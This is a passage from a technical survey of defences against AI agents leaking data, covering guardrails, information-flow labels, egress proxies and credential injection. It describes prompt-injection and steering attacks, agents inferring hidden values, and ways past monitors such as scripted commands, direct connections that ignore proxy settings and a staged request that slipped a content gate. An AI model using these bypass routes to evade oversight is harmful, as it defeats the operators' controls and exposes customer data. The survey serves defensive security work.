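Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four of 1,065 runs with OBPE, the agent worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, it searched the hidden email field for different words and inferred its contents from the number of matches. OBPE also has to know which field is which, and most tools don't describe the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular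 MCP servers did.

### Effects that the arguments don't show

In call D, the guardrail can at least see that the command contains an outside address. If the agent instead saves the command in `report.sh` and then runs `bash report.sh`, the second call contains neither the address nor the name of the log. A guardrail could read the script when the agent saves it, but the script might build the address from fragments or download more code when it runs. Parsing the code helps with simple cases but can't reveal everything a program will do.

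LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it can't predict, including general shell commands. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped in the prompt injection tests. This is safe, but it rules out agents that need a shell. The furniture shop's agent only needs to report failed refunds, so the shop could do better by replacing the shell with a tool that takes a log file and a destination. The guardrail could then open the file and search it for keys before anything left.

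A guardrail can also miss a leak because it treats the call as harmless. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a check that asks for confirmation before sensitive tool calls but skips any call to a tool the operator marked as read-only. Fetching a web page looks read-only because it changes nothing in the shop's systems. If the shop marked `fetch_url` as read-only, call B would send Marlow's address out without any check.

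A guardrail that reads only tool calls doesn't check the agent's written reply, so it would miss another customer's address in the shop agent's chat reply to Marlow. Among the customer-service and travel attacks whose harm was in the reply itself, 30.2% succeeded with LeanGuard in place, compared with 41.0% without it.

### Calls the guardrail never receives

Some actions don't pass through the guardrail. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action, and works out which of them each kind of guardrail can check. A gateway, which sits between the agent and its tool servers, checks only the calls that the operator routes through it. A check inside the agent's software covers the calls that this software hands to its tools, but it misses connections that a tool's code opens by itself and anything a background program does after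 the call that started it has ended.

Toyoda and colleagues examined this with an agent that had both its own permission check and the gateway from Microsoft's toolkit. Of 15 actions, the two guardrails checked all seven tool calls. The other eight, which included direct network connections, file writes and access to credentials, went ahead unchecked. The researchers chose the 15 actions to cover different routes, so this doesn't mean that half of an ordinary agent's actions escape checks. A check also doesn't mean that the guardrail made the right decision. The researchers tested only four of the 15 routes and analysed the designs for the rest.

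MCP servers are a common example. In call C, the guardrail can rename the photograph before it reaches the issue tracker's MCP server, but it can't check where the server then sends the photograph.

If a guardrail runs inside the agent's process, other code in that process can also bypass it. Yuan and colleagues' patch works only on calls that go through the patched library, so it misses calls from code the agent runs that contacts a service directly. They state that their system doesn't defend against this.

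The operator can make a guardrail harder to bypass by moving passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, as OBPE does. The database then rejects requests that skip the guardrail because they have no password. But this only protects systems that require a password or key. The debugging service in call D accepts uploads from anyone, so a program that bypasses the guardrail can still send it the log.

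## What does a check gain by remembering what the agent has read?

The furniture shop's rules look for text that matches Ines Marlow's record, so they miss a summary or translation of it. A check that remembers the agent opened the record before writing the email can treat the email as customer data, whatever the wording.

Some leaks contain no sensitive text. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe an attack in which an outsider shares a page of true and invented statements about someone's private life and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete the true statements, so the outsider learns which they are even though the agent has written nothing.

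### How labels work

Information-flow control tracks data through a program, and its basic rules date from the 1970s. Software attaches a taint label to each piece of data at its source, copies the label onto anything derived from that data, and checks the label before the data reaches a sink.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the method to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. A FIDES label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES gives the result the stricter label:

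- Only people who may read both pieces may read the result.
- The result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted.

Suppose the shop lets its staff, Marlow and the courier read her address, but lets only its staff and Marlow read her order history. Then only staff and Marlow may read a sentence that draws on both.

A language model complicates this because anything in its context may influence its output. FIDES therefore gives each output the combined label of the whole context. This is often stricter than necessary, but it prevents the agent from removing a label by rewording the data.

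Before a call runs, FIDES checks the call's labels against a policy for that tool. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An operator can require either or both.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues labeled an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely. To label its own data, the shop would have to decide who may read each field in its database. Wu and Gong removed this information in their tests of written rules. FIDES stores it with the data so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

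### Following a customer record through FIDES

With the labels above, the agent's work on Marlow's ticket could go as follows.

1. At the start, the context contains only the shop's instructions, which carry no restriction on readers.
2. The agent opens Marlow's record. Putting it in the context would tighten the context's label, so FIDES stores each field as a variable and shows the model only the variables' names. The context's label doesn't change.
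3. The agent asks to inspect the address and the order history. FIDES puts both in the context, which only staff and Marlow may now read.
4. The agent calls `fetch_url` with the address in the query, as in call B. The model wrote this URL in a context that only staff and Marlow may read, and whoever runs the lookup site is neither. FIDES refuses the call.

The refusal doesn't depend on the text of the URL, so writing the address backwards wouldn't get around it. FIDES would also refuse call A, because the owner of the mistyped mailbox isn't a permitted reader either.

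It would also refuse call D, which posts the log containing the API key, but only because the agent had already read Marlow's record. On a ticket where the agent had read nothing private, the command's text would be labeled unrestricted, and the shell would send the log to the debugging service without the key entering the agent's context.

The same rule blocks harmless calls. After step 3, the agent can't email the courier even to say that a table has a broken leg, because the context contains an order history that the courier may not read. To avoid this, the agent can skip the inspection and have a quarantined model, an isolated second language model with no tools, write the email from the address alone. FIDES stores the result as a new variable with the address's label, which permits the courier to read it.

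The agent can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which has little room for an attacker's instructions. The operator may therefore let the agent read the answer without treating the context as untrusted. The restriction protects secrets less well, because each answer can reveal one bit of information. Twenty answers to well-chosen questions are enough to identify one address out of a million.

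FIDES tracks the data that goes into a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent emails the courier only about customers who have asked for refunds, the courier can work out which customers asked for them. Costa and colleagues accept this because the stricter alternative would forbid nearly every outward action once the agent had read anything private.

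An operator worried about accidents also needs a stricter policy than the one Costa and colleagues used for most sending tools in their tests. That policy allowed an email if its recipients were permitted to read its contents or if no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it. They reasoned that a forbidden disclosure in a trusted context is probably intentional. But calls A and B can be accidental, and the second condition would allow them whenever the shop treated everything in the context as trusted.

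### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark Yu and colleagues used for NOMOS. Without policy checks, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored.

The checks also stopped ordinary work. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, with the benchmark's four task groups weighted equally.

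| Agent | Policy checks | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues' most favourable figure, a loss of 6.3 percentage points, compares the ordinary agent with FIDES when both use o1 and have their checks off. It measures the effect of working with variables, not of the protection. With the checks on, FIDES completes 61% of tasks, 23 points below the unprotected agent but 16 points above an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks.

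Many of the remaining failures are intentional. In the banking tasks, for example, a user may ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment the user wanted. GPT-4o also confused variable names and inspected data unnecessarily more often than o1 did. Both models are old, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

The results are more informative about steered leaks than accidental ones. AgentDojo doesn't label confidential data. The researchers inferred some confidentiality labels from the tasks, but in the tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted. They didn't test hiding data because it is private, which is what keeps Marlow's record out of the context in step 2.

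Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from Microsoft, that such comparisons are uneven because the protected agent has to finish without human help, while the unprotected one acts as though a person had approved every risky call. Many companies already require that approval. The researchers therefore built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

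### Planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that plans the task before the planning model reads any outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. For the furniture shop, a plan might be:

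```
ticket  = read_ticket(4471)
contact = ask_quarantined("Which claims address is given?", ticket)
record  = read_customer(ticket.customer_id)
send_email(contact, record.address)
```

An attacker who writes the ticket can't add a call to this plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the ticket. The attacker can still supply their own email address as the value of `contact`. To catch this, the interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Before the email goes out, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and these records. It can refuse the call because the recipient came from an untrusted ticket, or because that recipient may not read Marlow's address.

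Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing steps the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering. If the shop's plan offers a refund for severe damage and a repair otherwise, the customer's description determines which one the customer gets. The method is also hard to apply to agents that work by clicking on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a click is meaningless unless you know what is on the screen, so a policy has little to check.

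Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. Kolluri and colleagues, citing both the FIDES and CaMeL papers, put the loss of completed AgentDojo tasks at up to 30%. Other researchers found a larger loss when they ran CaMeL themselves. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, about 30%. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result. Both papers present competing systems, and the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to the benchmark, so their figures may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete.

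Most of the loss in task completion seems to come from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), turning them on cut CaMeL to 18 of 48 tasks, while the paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many with its enforcement always on. That agent can endorse data, which means relabelling it as trusted after some check or decision. Endorsement let it complete tasks it otherwise could not, but measurably reduced security. Some tasks also need a data flow that no safe policy would allow, so completing every AgentDojo task isn't a reasonable target.

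Nikolaou and colleagues address a different problem, the work an agent wastes on a plan that will fail. CaMeL applies its policies as the plan runs, so it may refuse the last step after the agent has done everything else. Their system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives it as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. This covers rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a refund, but rules that depend on actual values still have to be checked when the tool is called.

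### Rules over a call's history

A label reduces everything the agent has read to a single mark. Palumbo and colleagues keep more of the history. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Operators write policies in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Adapted to the shop, the central example in their paper would be:

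```
tainted(E) :- from_stranger(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

private(E) :- customer_record(E).
private(E) :- depends_on(E, F), private(F).

deny(A) :- sends_outside(A), tainted(A), private(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first two rules make an event tainted if it came from a stranger or depends on another tainted event, however many steps back. The next two do the same for customer data. The last rule blocks any call that sends something outside and depends on both tainted events and customer data.

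This policy is meant to stop attacks, so it would allow an accidental leak that involved no stranger. The shop could cover accidents by replacing `tainted(A)` with `not approved_recipient(A)`. A policy in the same language can also require an approval somewhere in a call's history. Datalog always returns an answer on a finite set of facts, so a policy check can't leave the agent waiting forever. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE matched information-flow control on security in AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks.

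The check is only as reliable as the graph it uses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that history-based checks enforce dependencies between calls only when the monitor observes them. If a tool's code opens its own connection, as some tools did in Toyoda and colleagues' tests, FORGE has no event to check.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks individual database records. In one example, a user asks for Joyce's healthcare records, and the agent can't find them and returns Jake's instead. A format check would pass the reply because each value looks valid. The system represents tool calls, results and the final reply as database tables, and a policy restricts which records may supply a value. For example, a policy could require that any social security number in the reply belong to the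 patient the user named. Because policies also cover the reply, a similar one would catch the shop's agent if it gave Marlow another customer's address.

When a call fails, the agent receives the rule it broke and a list of acceptable sources. It must then rebuild the call as a database query, so the system can check which records supplied the values without guessing what the model drew on. Across four benchmarks, this lowered attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14% and raised task completion by up to 12.7%. A model helped write policies for individual tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand, but the shop's agent would need rules that work for new requests. Some policies also use a language model to judge content, such as whether a file contains an API key, and those checks can be wrong.

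### When labels spread too far

The main objection to tracking is that labels accumulate. Once the shop's agent has read one private field, every later output carries its label, and eventually the agent can hardly send anything. Researchers call this label creep or over-tainting. It also affects FORGE if the graph links each call to everything the agent has read.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated the problem without a language model. They generated tasks made of linked tool calls, spread the calls over several agents, and marked some of the calls as sources of sensitive data. Any agent that received sensitive data was labeled sensitive for the rest of the task. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label.

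With 20 calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents talk directly. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share. The shop could do the same by letting one agent read customer records and another fetch web pages. Adding agents also lowered the share, though the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated the problem. The measure overstates the harm in one respect, because a policy wouldn't necessarily block a call that runs under a sensitive label.

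Quarantined reading delays label creep by keeping data out of the context until the agent needs it. Selective propagation tries to give an output only the labels of the data that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer using only those messages. The new answer can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't see the other messages when rewriting it.

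Estimating the influence without rewriting the answer is riskier. *Sightline* (2026) tests such an estimate on AgentDojo with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The estimate removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the next best method, and its miss rate was 3.9% of episodes. With such an estimate, the operator can no longer be certain that a private value keeps its label.

Declassification deliberately removes a confidentiality label, usually after a check. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether private data is safe to release depends on the situation, so a person has to approve each call that would release it. They included endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, because one decision can replace many. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once. Otherwise the context would be untrusted, and the agent would need approval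 for each job.

Shim and colleagues automate declassification with FlowSeal, which combines deterministic tracking with a model-based check. Software outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares something, tracks which protected records the agent has read, and classifies the destination. When protected data may be about to leave, an isolated model compares the proposed output with those records. The agent can't skip this step, and the isolated model doesn't read the conversation, where an attacker may have misled the agent.

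Their attacks were ordinary requests, such as an invitation to fill in part of a shared document. These requests extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items from an agent with detailed written instructions about consent, while older attacks extracted at most 3.0%. FlowSeal cut leakage in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and kept it between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leaks from the clean-up attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under an existing model-based defence. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best alternative.

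This is the strongest evidence here that tracking can stop leaks without blocking most work, but Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection, which they expect other defences to handle. Their results therefore apply to outsiders who persuade the agent, not to hidden text that takes control of it.

### How often tracking is wrong

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured tracking errors directly in *Ghost in the Agent*. They built 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks and recorded whether data from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sink. Their tool, NeuroTaint, compares meanings to find paraphrased data. If it finds none, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent still makes the call.

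About 92% of the flows that NeuroTaint flagged were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Blocking every flagged call would therefore stop some calls wrongly and still miss some real flows. NeuroTaint can't block calls, though, because it analyses an agent's logs after the fact.

On a combined score for both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. Cai and colleagues say FIDES checks the path between tools, so it flags any report written after a web search, whether or not the report uses the search results. They also count it as missing a case in which a poisoned search result makes the agent send data to an attacker's site. The result changes which tool the agent chooses, so the call need not contain any of its text. But under the policy that Costa and colleagues describe for consequential actions, FIDES would refuse that call because the agent chose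 it after reading untrusted text, even if FIDES could not explain how the text influenced the choice.

The loss of labels between sessions is harder to dismiss. In another scenario, an agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and, three days later, puts it in a report during a new session. The labels existed only while the first session ran, so nothing marked the forecast as confidential when the agent read it again. The shop's agent would have the same problem if it saved a note about Marlow's delivery and used it on another ticket the next week, unless the shop stored the label with the note.

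## What does a proxy at the network edge see, and what does it miss?

A script can hide call D from a guardrail, but it still has to open a connection to the debugging service. An egress proxy can check that connection no matter which program opened it, provided the program has no other way to reach the network.

### Forcing traffic through the proxy

Claude Code's sandbox takes away the other ways, so programs inside it have to use the proxy, which runs outside. Anthropic connects the sandbox to the proxy with a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the details of what happens when the agent runs a shell command:

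1. The operating system starts the command inside the sandbox. Any program that the command starts has the same limits.
2. A program that wants a web page sends its request through the socket to the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user about each new domain unless an administrator has chosen to block unlisted ones.
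4. If the domain is permitted, the proxy opens the connection for the program.

A weaker method is to set `HTTP_PROXY`, an environment variable that tells programs which proxy to use. Most programs follow this setting, but they can ignore it. Coder's *httpjail 0.3.0*, the documentation for a tool that restricts programs' web access, calls this "weak mode". The tool forces all traffic through its proxy on Linux but uses weak mode on macOS, where the system's packet filter can't redirect a single user's traffic.

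Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, tested whether an agent could bypass a proxy on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. The agent's `HTTP_PROXY` setting pointed to a proxy that refused everything. The proxy blocked an ordinary web request, but when the agent opened a direct connection, its request reached the forbidden service and delivered its data.

On a server, the operator can use firewall rules to block traffic that bypasses the proxy. A 2026 blog post from CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes an agent whose requests all go through the web server NGINX, and the firewall drops all other outgoing traffic.

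Exceptions can reopen the direct path. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and the user can approve. Commands on an exclusion list always run outside the sandbox. An administrator can turn off the retries, but can't stop developers from adding commands to the exclusion list.

### What the proxy can read

How much a proxy can read depends on how much of the connection it inspects. At a minimum, it sees the IP address and port. It usually sees the hostname too, because the client names the site when it asks the proxy for a connection, and again in the ClientHello, the opening message of TLS. However, Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one, and recommends TLS inspection to operators who need a stronger guarantee.

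With TLS inspection, the proxy can also read the method (such as GET, which requests a page, or POST, which sends data), the path, the headers and the body. For the shop's four calls, this would give:

| Call | IP address | Hostname | Added by TLS inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, email to a mistyped address | A server at the mail provider | The mail provider | The recipient and the customer record |
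| B, address in a URL | The lookup site's server | The lookup site | The full URL, with Marlow's home address |
| C, name in a filename | The issue tracker's server | The issue tracker | The filename and the image |
| D, log containing an API key | The debugging service's server | The debugging service | The log, with the key |

The table assumes that all four requests start on the shop's network. Without inspection, the proxy might stop call D because the agent has never contacted the debugging service before. It can't tell call A from the emails the agent sends all day.

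### The price of TLS inspection

To read an encrypted request, the proxy has to stand in for the website. When the agent connects to the lookup site, the proxy presents a certificate for that site, signed by the proxy's own certificate authority (CA). It decrypts the request, reads it, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. The client accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts that CA, so the operator has to install the CA certificate in the sandbox.

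Some programs don't look for the proxy's certificate where the operator put it. On macOS, curl and most other command-line tools read the certificate's location from environment variables, according to Coder. Programs written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, use the system keychain instead, and can't connect until the operator installs the certificate there.

Go programs can fail certificate checks in Claude Code's macOS sandbox even without an inspecting proxy. Anthropic suggests adding them to the exclusion list, which lets them bypass the proxy. For operators who use an inspecting proxy, it instead suggests a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

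Inspection also creates a new place where secrets exist unencrypted. The proxy decrypts every customer record and password that the agent legitimately sends, and it holds a signing key that an attacker could use to impersonate any website to the agent. Custom-built filters have also had defects. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy it wrote itself.

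### Scanning each request

Pipelock, an open-source proxy for AI agents, puts every request through a series of checks. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes version 2.3.0, which had 11 stages and 48 patterns for credentials and financial data. The documentation for version 3.7.0, as reproduced by the software directory Glama, lists 65 patterns and an order of checks that runs roughly as follows:

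1. Pipelock checks the URL's length and format, and looks for known tricks such as hidden line breaks.
2. It compares the host with the allowlist and blocklist, and refuses forbidden internal addresses.
3. It searches the URL for credentials.
4. It measures how random the path, query and subdomain look.
5. It looks for a second URL inside the query.
6. It looks up the host's IP address and checks that the name doesn't lead to an internal machine.
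7. It applies a rate limit and a data budget, which caps how much the agent can send to each domain.

The proxy searches for credentials before it looks up the hostname, because a DNS lookup sends the hostname outside the trust boundary. If an agent put a key in the hostname and the lookup came first, the key would leak even if the proxy then refused the request.

Pipelock also decodes common encodings such as base64 and hexadecimal before it compares text with its patterns. For some kinds of number, it then computes a checksum. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, depends on the other digits. A random 16-digit order number passes this check only one time in ten, so the checksum prevents most of the false alarms such numbers would cause.

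The test for randomness looks for secrets that match no pattern. A common measure is entropy, the average number of bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the text made up of character c. A random 40-character key of letters and digits typically scores about 4.8 bits, while "14 Alder Row" scores 3.4. A threshold between the two would flag the key in call D but not the home address in call B. The address wouldn't match Pipelock's built-in patterns either, because they cover credentials and financial identifiers. The shop would have to add its own rule for customer data.

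Data budgets limit bulk copying but don't prevent leaks of small secrets. A 40-character key is 40 bytes, which fits within any budget that lets the agent do its work.

Call D sends the log in the body of a request. Pipelock scans bodies too, but for an encrypted connection it needs TLS inspection. Without inspection, it checks only the hostname and URL that the client gives when it requests a connection. With inspection, it could find the key even if the agent had hidden the command in a script, as long as the key matched a pattern or looked random enough.

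Encrypted secrets are harder to catch. If a secret is encrypted with an attacker's public key and placed in a URL, Pipelock's default mode logs but doesn't block it, and logs it only if the randomness test flags it. Strict mode prevents this by refusing all hosts that aren't on the allowlist. These descriptions come from Pipelock's developers, though they also publish agent-egress-bench, a set of test attacks that anyone can run.

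Pipelock can't read images, audio or video, so it would miss any readable delivery label in the photograph in call C. In *What Pipelock Inspects, And What Tool Policy Inspects Instead*, Pipelock's developer, Waldrep, estimates that running text recognition on every uploaded image would raise the proxy's computing load about tenfold. Waldrep recommends a rule on the tool call instead. For example, if an agent wants to take a screenshot of an administration page, the page's URL is text, so a guardrail can refuse the call before the image exists. That doesn't help with Marlow's photograph, which a customer took and which has no revealing URL.

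### Holding each connection for approval

Once an operator approves a host, most proxies allow every later connection to it. If someone at the shop approves the upload in call D after reading the log, a different program could then send a different file to the debugging service under the same approval.

Connection escrow, the system that Gopalakrishna built in October 2026, ties each approval to one connection. It supervises a pod, which is a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together, and places a small program in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Call D would go as follows:

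1. The shell command asks the kernel to connect to the debugging service. The kernel program records the connection's unique identifier, its destination and the process that asked for it. It then replaces the destination with the address of an interceptor outside the pod, so the debugging service hasn't received anything yet.
2. The interceptor works out which program and which pod opened the connection. It also holds the first bytes the command sends, up to 4 KiB. If these are unencrypted, they contain the method and path. If they are encrypted, they normally contain the hostname.
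3. The interceptor sends this information to a verifier, which runs in a separate container and has its own signing key.
4. The verifier applies the operator's rules, or waits for a person to decide, and returns a signed verdict. The verdict names the connection, the destination and a fingerprint of the first bytes. It expires after a set time and works only once.
5. If the verdict is an approval and every detail matches, the interceptor connects to the debugging service and passes on the bytes it was holding. Otherwise, or if no verdict arrives in time, it resets the connection.

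The agent can't approve its own request, because the kernel program also redirects any connection to the verifier, and the verifier's rules refuse it.

Limiting each approval to one connection helps most when a person or a detailed check decides each case. If the shop has a standing rule allowing the agent to contact the courier, the verifier will approve every new connection to the courier, including one that carries the wrong data. The verifier can still apply different rules to different pods and cap how many connections each pod may open.

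Gopalakrishna tested the system with 36 checks, and it passed them all. In some, an agent tried to reach a forbidden service from a child process or a renamed copy of a program. In others, the interceptor received a verdict that was signed with the wrong key, issued for another connection, expired, or already used. A version that relies on firewall rules instead of a kernel program passed the 33 checks that apply to it. The other three cover UDP, a protocol that sends data without setting up a connection. Only the kernel version restricts UDP.

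In the Kubernetes comparison, escrow blocked both the ordinary request and the direct one that bypassed the `HTTP_PROXY` setting. In a separate run, six pods opened 600 permitted connections, and the system held and released every one.

One researcher wrote both the system and its 36 tests, which are a list of known tricks, so passing them all doesn't show how often new attacks would fail. The design assumes an attacker may control everything inside the pod but can't break out of it or take over the machine. The prototype covers only IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, so an agent with an IPv6 connection would need a separate block for that traffic.

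### Reading the text before encryption

Escrow in its basic form reads only the start of a connection. Gopalakrishna added a content gate that checks what the agent sends afterwards without decrypting the traffic. Programs usually encrypt web requests by passing the text to a TLS library. The gate attaches a probe to the library's write function and copies the text before it is encrypted, while the interceptor holds the encrypted result. A classifier scores the text, and the interceptor then releases the encrypted data or resets the connection. The agent receives the real site's certificate, and the proxy needs no CA.

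The first version of the gate checked only the first piece of data on each connection. The agent got past it by sending a harmless GET request, keeping the connection open, and then sending a POST request containing a number that resembled a payment card number. The revised gate scores every write, and it let the GET request through and stopped the POST request. The results were the same for all three kinds of program tested: one with a shared copy of the OpenSSL library, one with OpenSSL built in, and one written in Go.

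These tests ran on one machine with TLS 1.2, an older version, and the classifier is a simple placeholder. The gate also reads only the first 16 KiB of each write. If the shop's refund software wrote a long log in a single write and the key was on the last line, the gate would score the log without reading the key.

The probe can't copy anything from a program that has its own encryption code, so the gate blocks the connection. But hostile code could write harmless text through the library while sending the real data another way. Gopalakrishna therefore recommends the content gate for honest agents that have read hostile text, and the connection hold for hostile code. TLS inspection takes more work to set up, but it reads the data sent over the network, so a decoy in the agent's memory doesn't affect it.

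### Keeping the key away from the agent

The checks so far look for secrets in outgoing data. Credential injection instead keeps the secret away from the agent, as OBPE does with database passwords. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key after the request leaves the sandbox.

By default, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit the environment variables of the process that started them, including any credentials stored there, and can read credential files such as those for Amazon's cloud services. The operator has to change the settings to prevent either.

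Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a product called outbound Workers, which are small programs that run outside a sandbox and handle the requests leaving it. The operator can write a separate function for each host. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the function for a private code server copies the request, adds a secret header and sends it on. Another looks up a different key for each sandbox. For the furniture shop, the rules could be:

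```
request to the payment service:
    if it is not a refund for the order on this ticket: REFUSE
    add the shop's API key
    send it on

request to any other permitted host:
    send it on without the key
```

This would remove the risk to the key in call D. The software that writes the log runs inside the sandbox, where there is no key, so the log can't contain it unless the payment service repeats the key in an error message. The key would then be safe even if the agent posted the log to the debugging service, hid the command in a script or encoded the file. The log might still contain Marlow's order, so the shop would have reason to check the upload.

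The agent can still use the key through the proxy, so the rule above checks the order as well as the host. An attacker who steers the agent could make it request refunds, but only ones the rules allow, and wouldn't have a key to use later from another machine.

Anthropic does something similar in the web version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, git has a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks each git operation, including whether a push goes to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

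A proxy that adds a header has to be able to change the request, so the agent's encryption can't run all the way to the payment service. The proxy also holds the keys. In Pipelock, the agent holds the secrets instead and has no direct network access, so its requests go through a proxy that stores no secrets. Someone who breaks into that proxy finds no stored keys, but the agent can still leak secrets in its requests, so Pipelock has to recognise them.

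Credential injection doesn't protect customer data, because the agent needs to read it. It also doesn't stop an attacker from supplying their own key, as in one incident where an agent uploaded a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Simple rules based on HTTP method can also miss customer data. One of Cloudflare's examples refuses every request except GET, so it would allow call B, a GET request with Marlow's address in the URL.

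### Connections that start somewhere else

A proxy can check only the traffic that passes through it. If the shop's agent uses a web-fetching tool that runs on the model provider's servers, those servers send the request in call B. The shop's proxy handles the traffic between the agent and the provider, but not the connection to the lookup site.

MCP servers cause the same problem, even on the user's own machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic first ran local MCP servers inside it, but moved them out because they were hard to audit, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some needed other programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.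 Remote servers never ran inside the virtual machine.

The shop can put its own tool servers behind the proxy. Anthropic's sandbox software can run MCP servers as well as shell commands, and a server inside it can contact only permitted domains. If someone else runs the server, the shop can check only what the agent sends to it, as Pipelock does with MCP traffic.

### What the traffic doesn't show

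Even with TLS inspection, the proxy receives requests without the conversation that led to them. Suppose the agent sends Marlow's address to the courier's booking service. This is appropriate if the courier is collecting the broken table and a leak if Marlow has cancelled the collection, but the request could be identical in both cases.

Tran and colleagues argue that fixed network rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. They propose giving each agent a sidecar, a separate program that handles all its outgoing messages and tool calls. The sidecar would apply rules to each one based on the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels on the data. A rule could then allow medical information to go to a health app but not to a restaurant-booking service.

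To save time, the sidecar would apply fixed rules to clear cases and use a model only when the answer depended on context. A central system that the agents can't reach would write the rules and send them to the sidecars to enforce.

Tran and colleagues present this as a reference design for further research. The task and the labels would need to reach the sidecar from somewhere other than the agent, because a steered agent could describe a leak as a delivery. Tran and colleagues propose that a trusted authority issue each task a narrow permission that can't be forged and that states the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. They leave open how detailed the permission should be. For Marlow's ticket, it might allow the courier to receive her address for one collection, and the shop would have to withdraw the permission if she cancelled.

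## Why is a list of approved destinations not enough?

The permission Tran and colleagues propose requires a new decision for every task, whereas an allowlist requires one for each destination. After that, checking a tool call against the list requires no judgement about its content.

A list of approved destinations works even if the data is disguised. If the debugging service in call D isn't on the furniture shop's list, the log can't get there, whether the API key inside it is in plain text, written backwards or encrypted. A scanner like Pipelock's could miss the encrypted key. According to PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security company, a successful prompt injection will probably fail to get data out if the agent can't contact an attacker-controlled domain.

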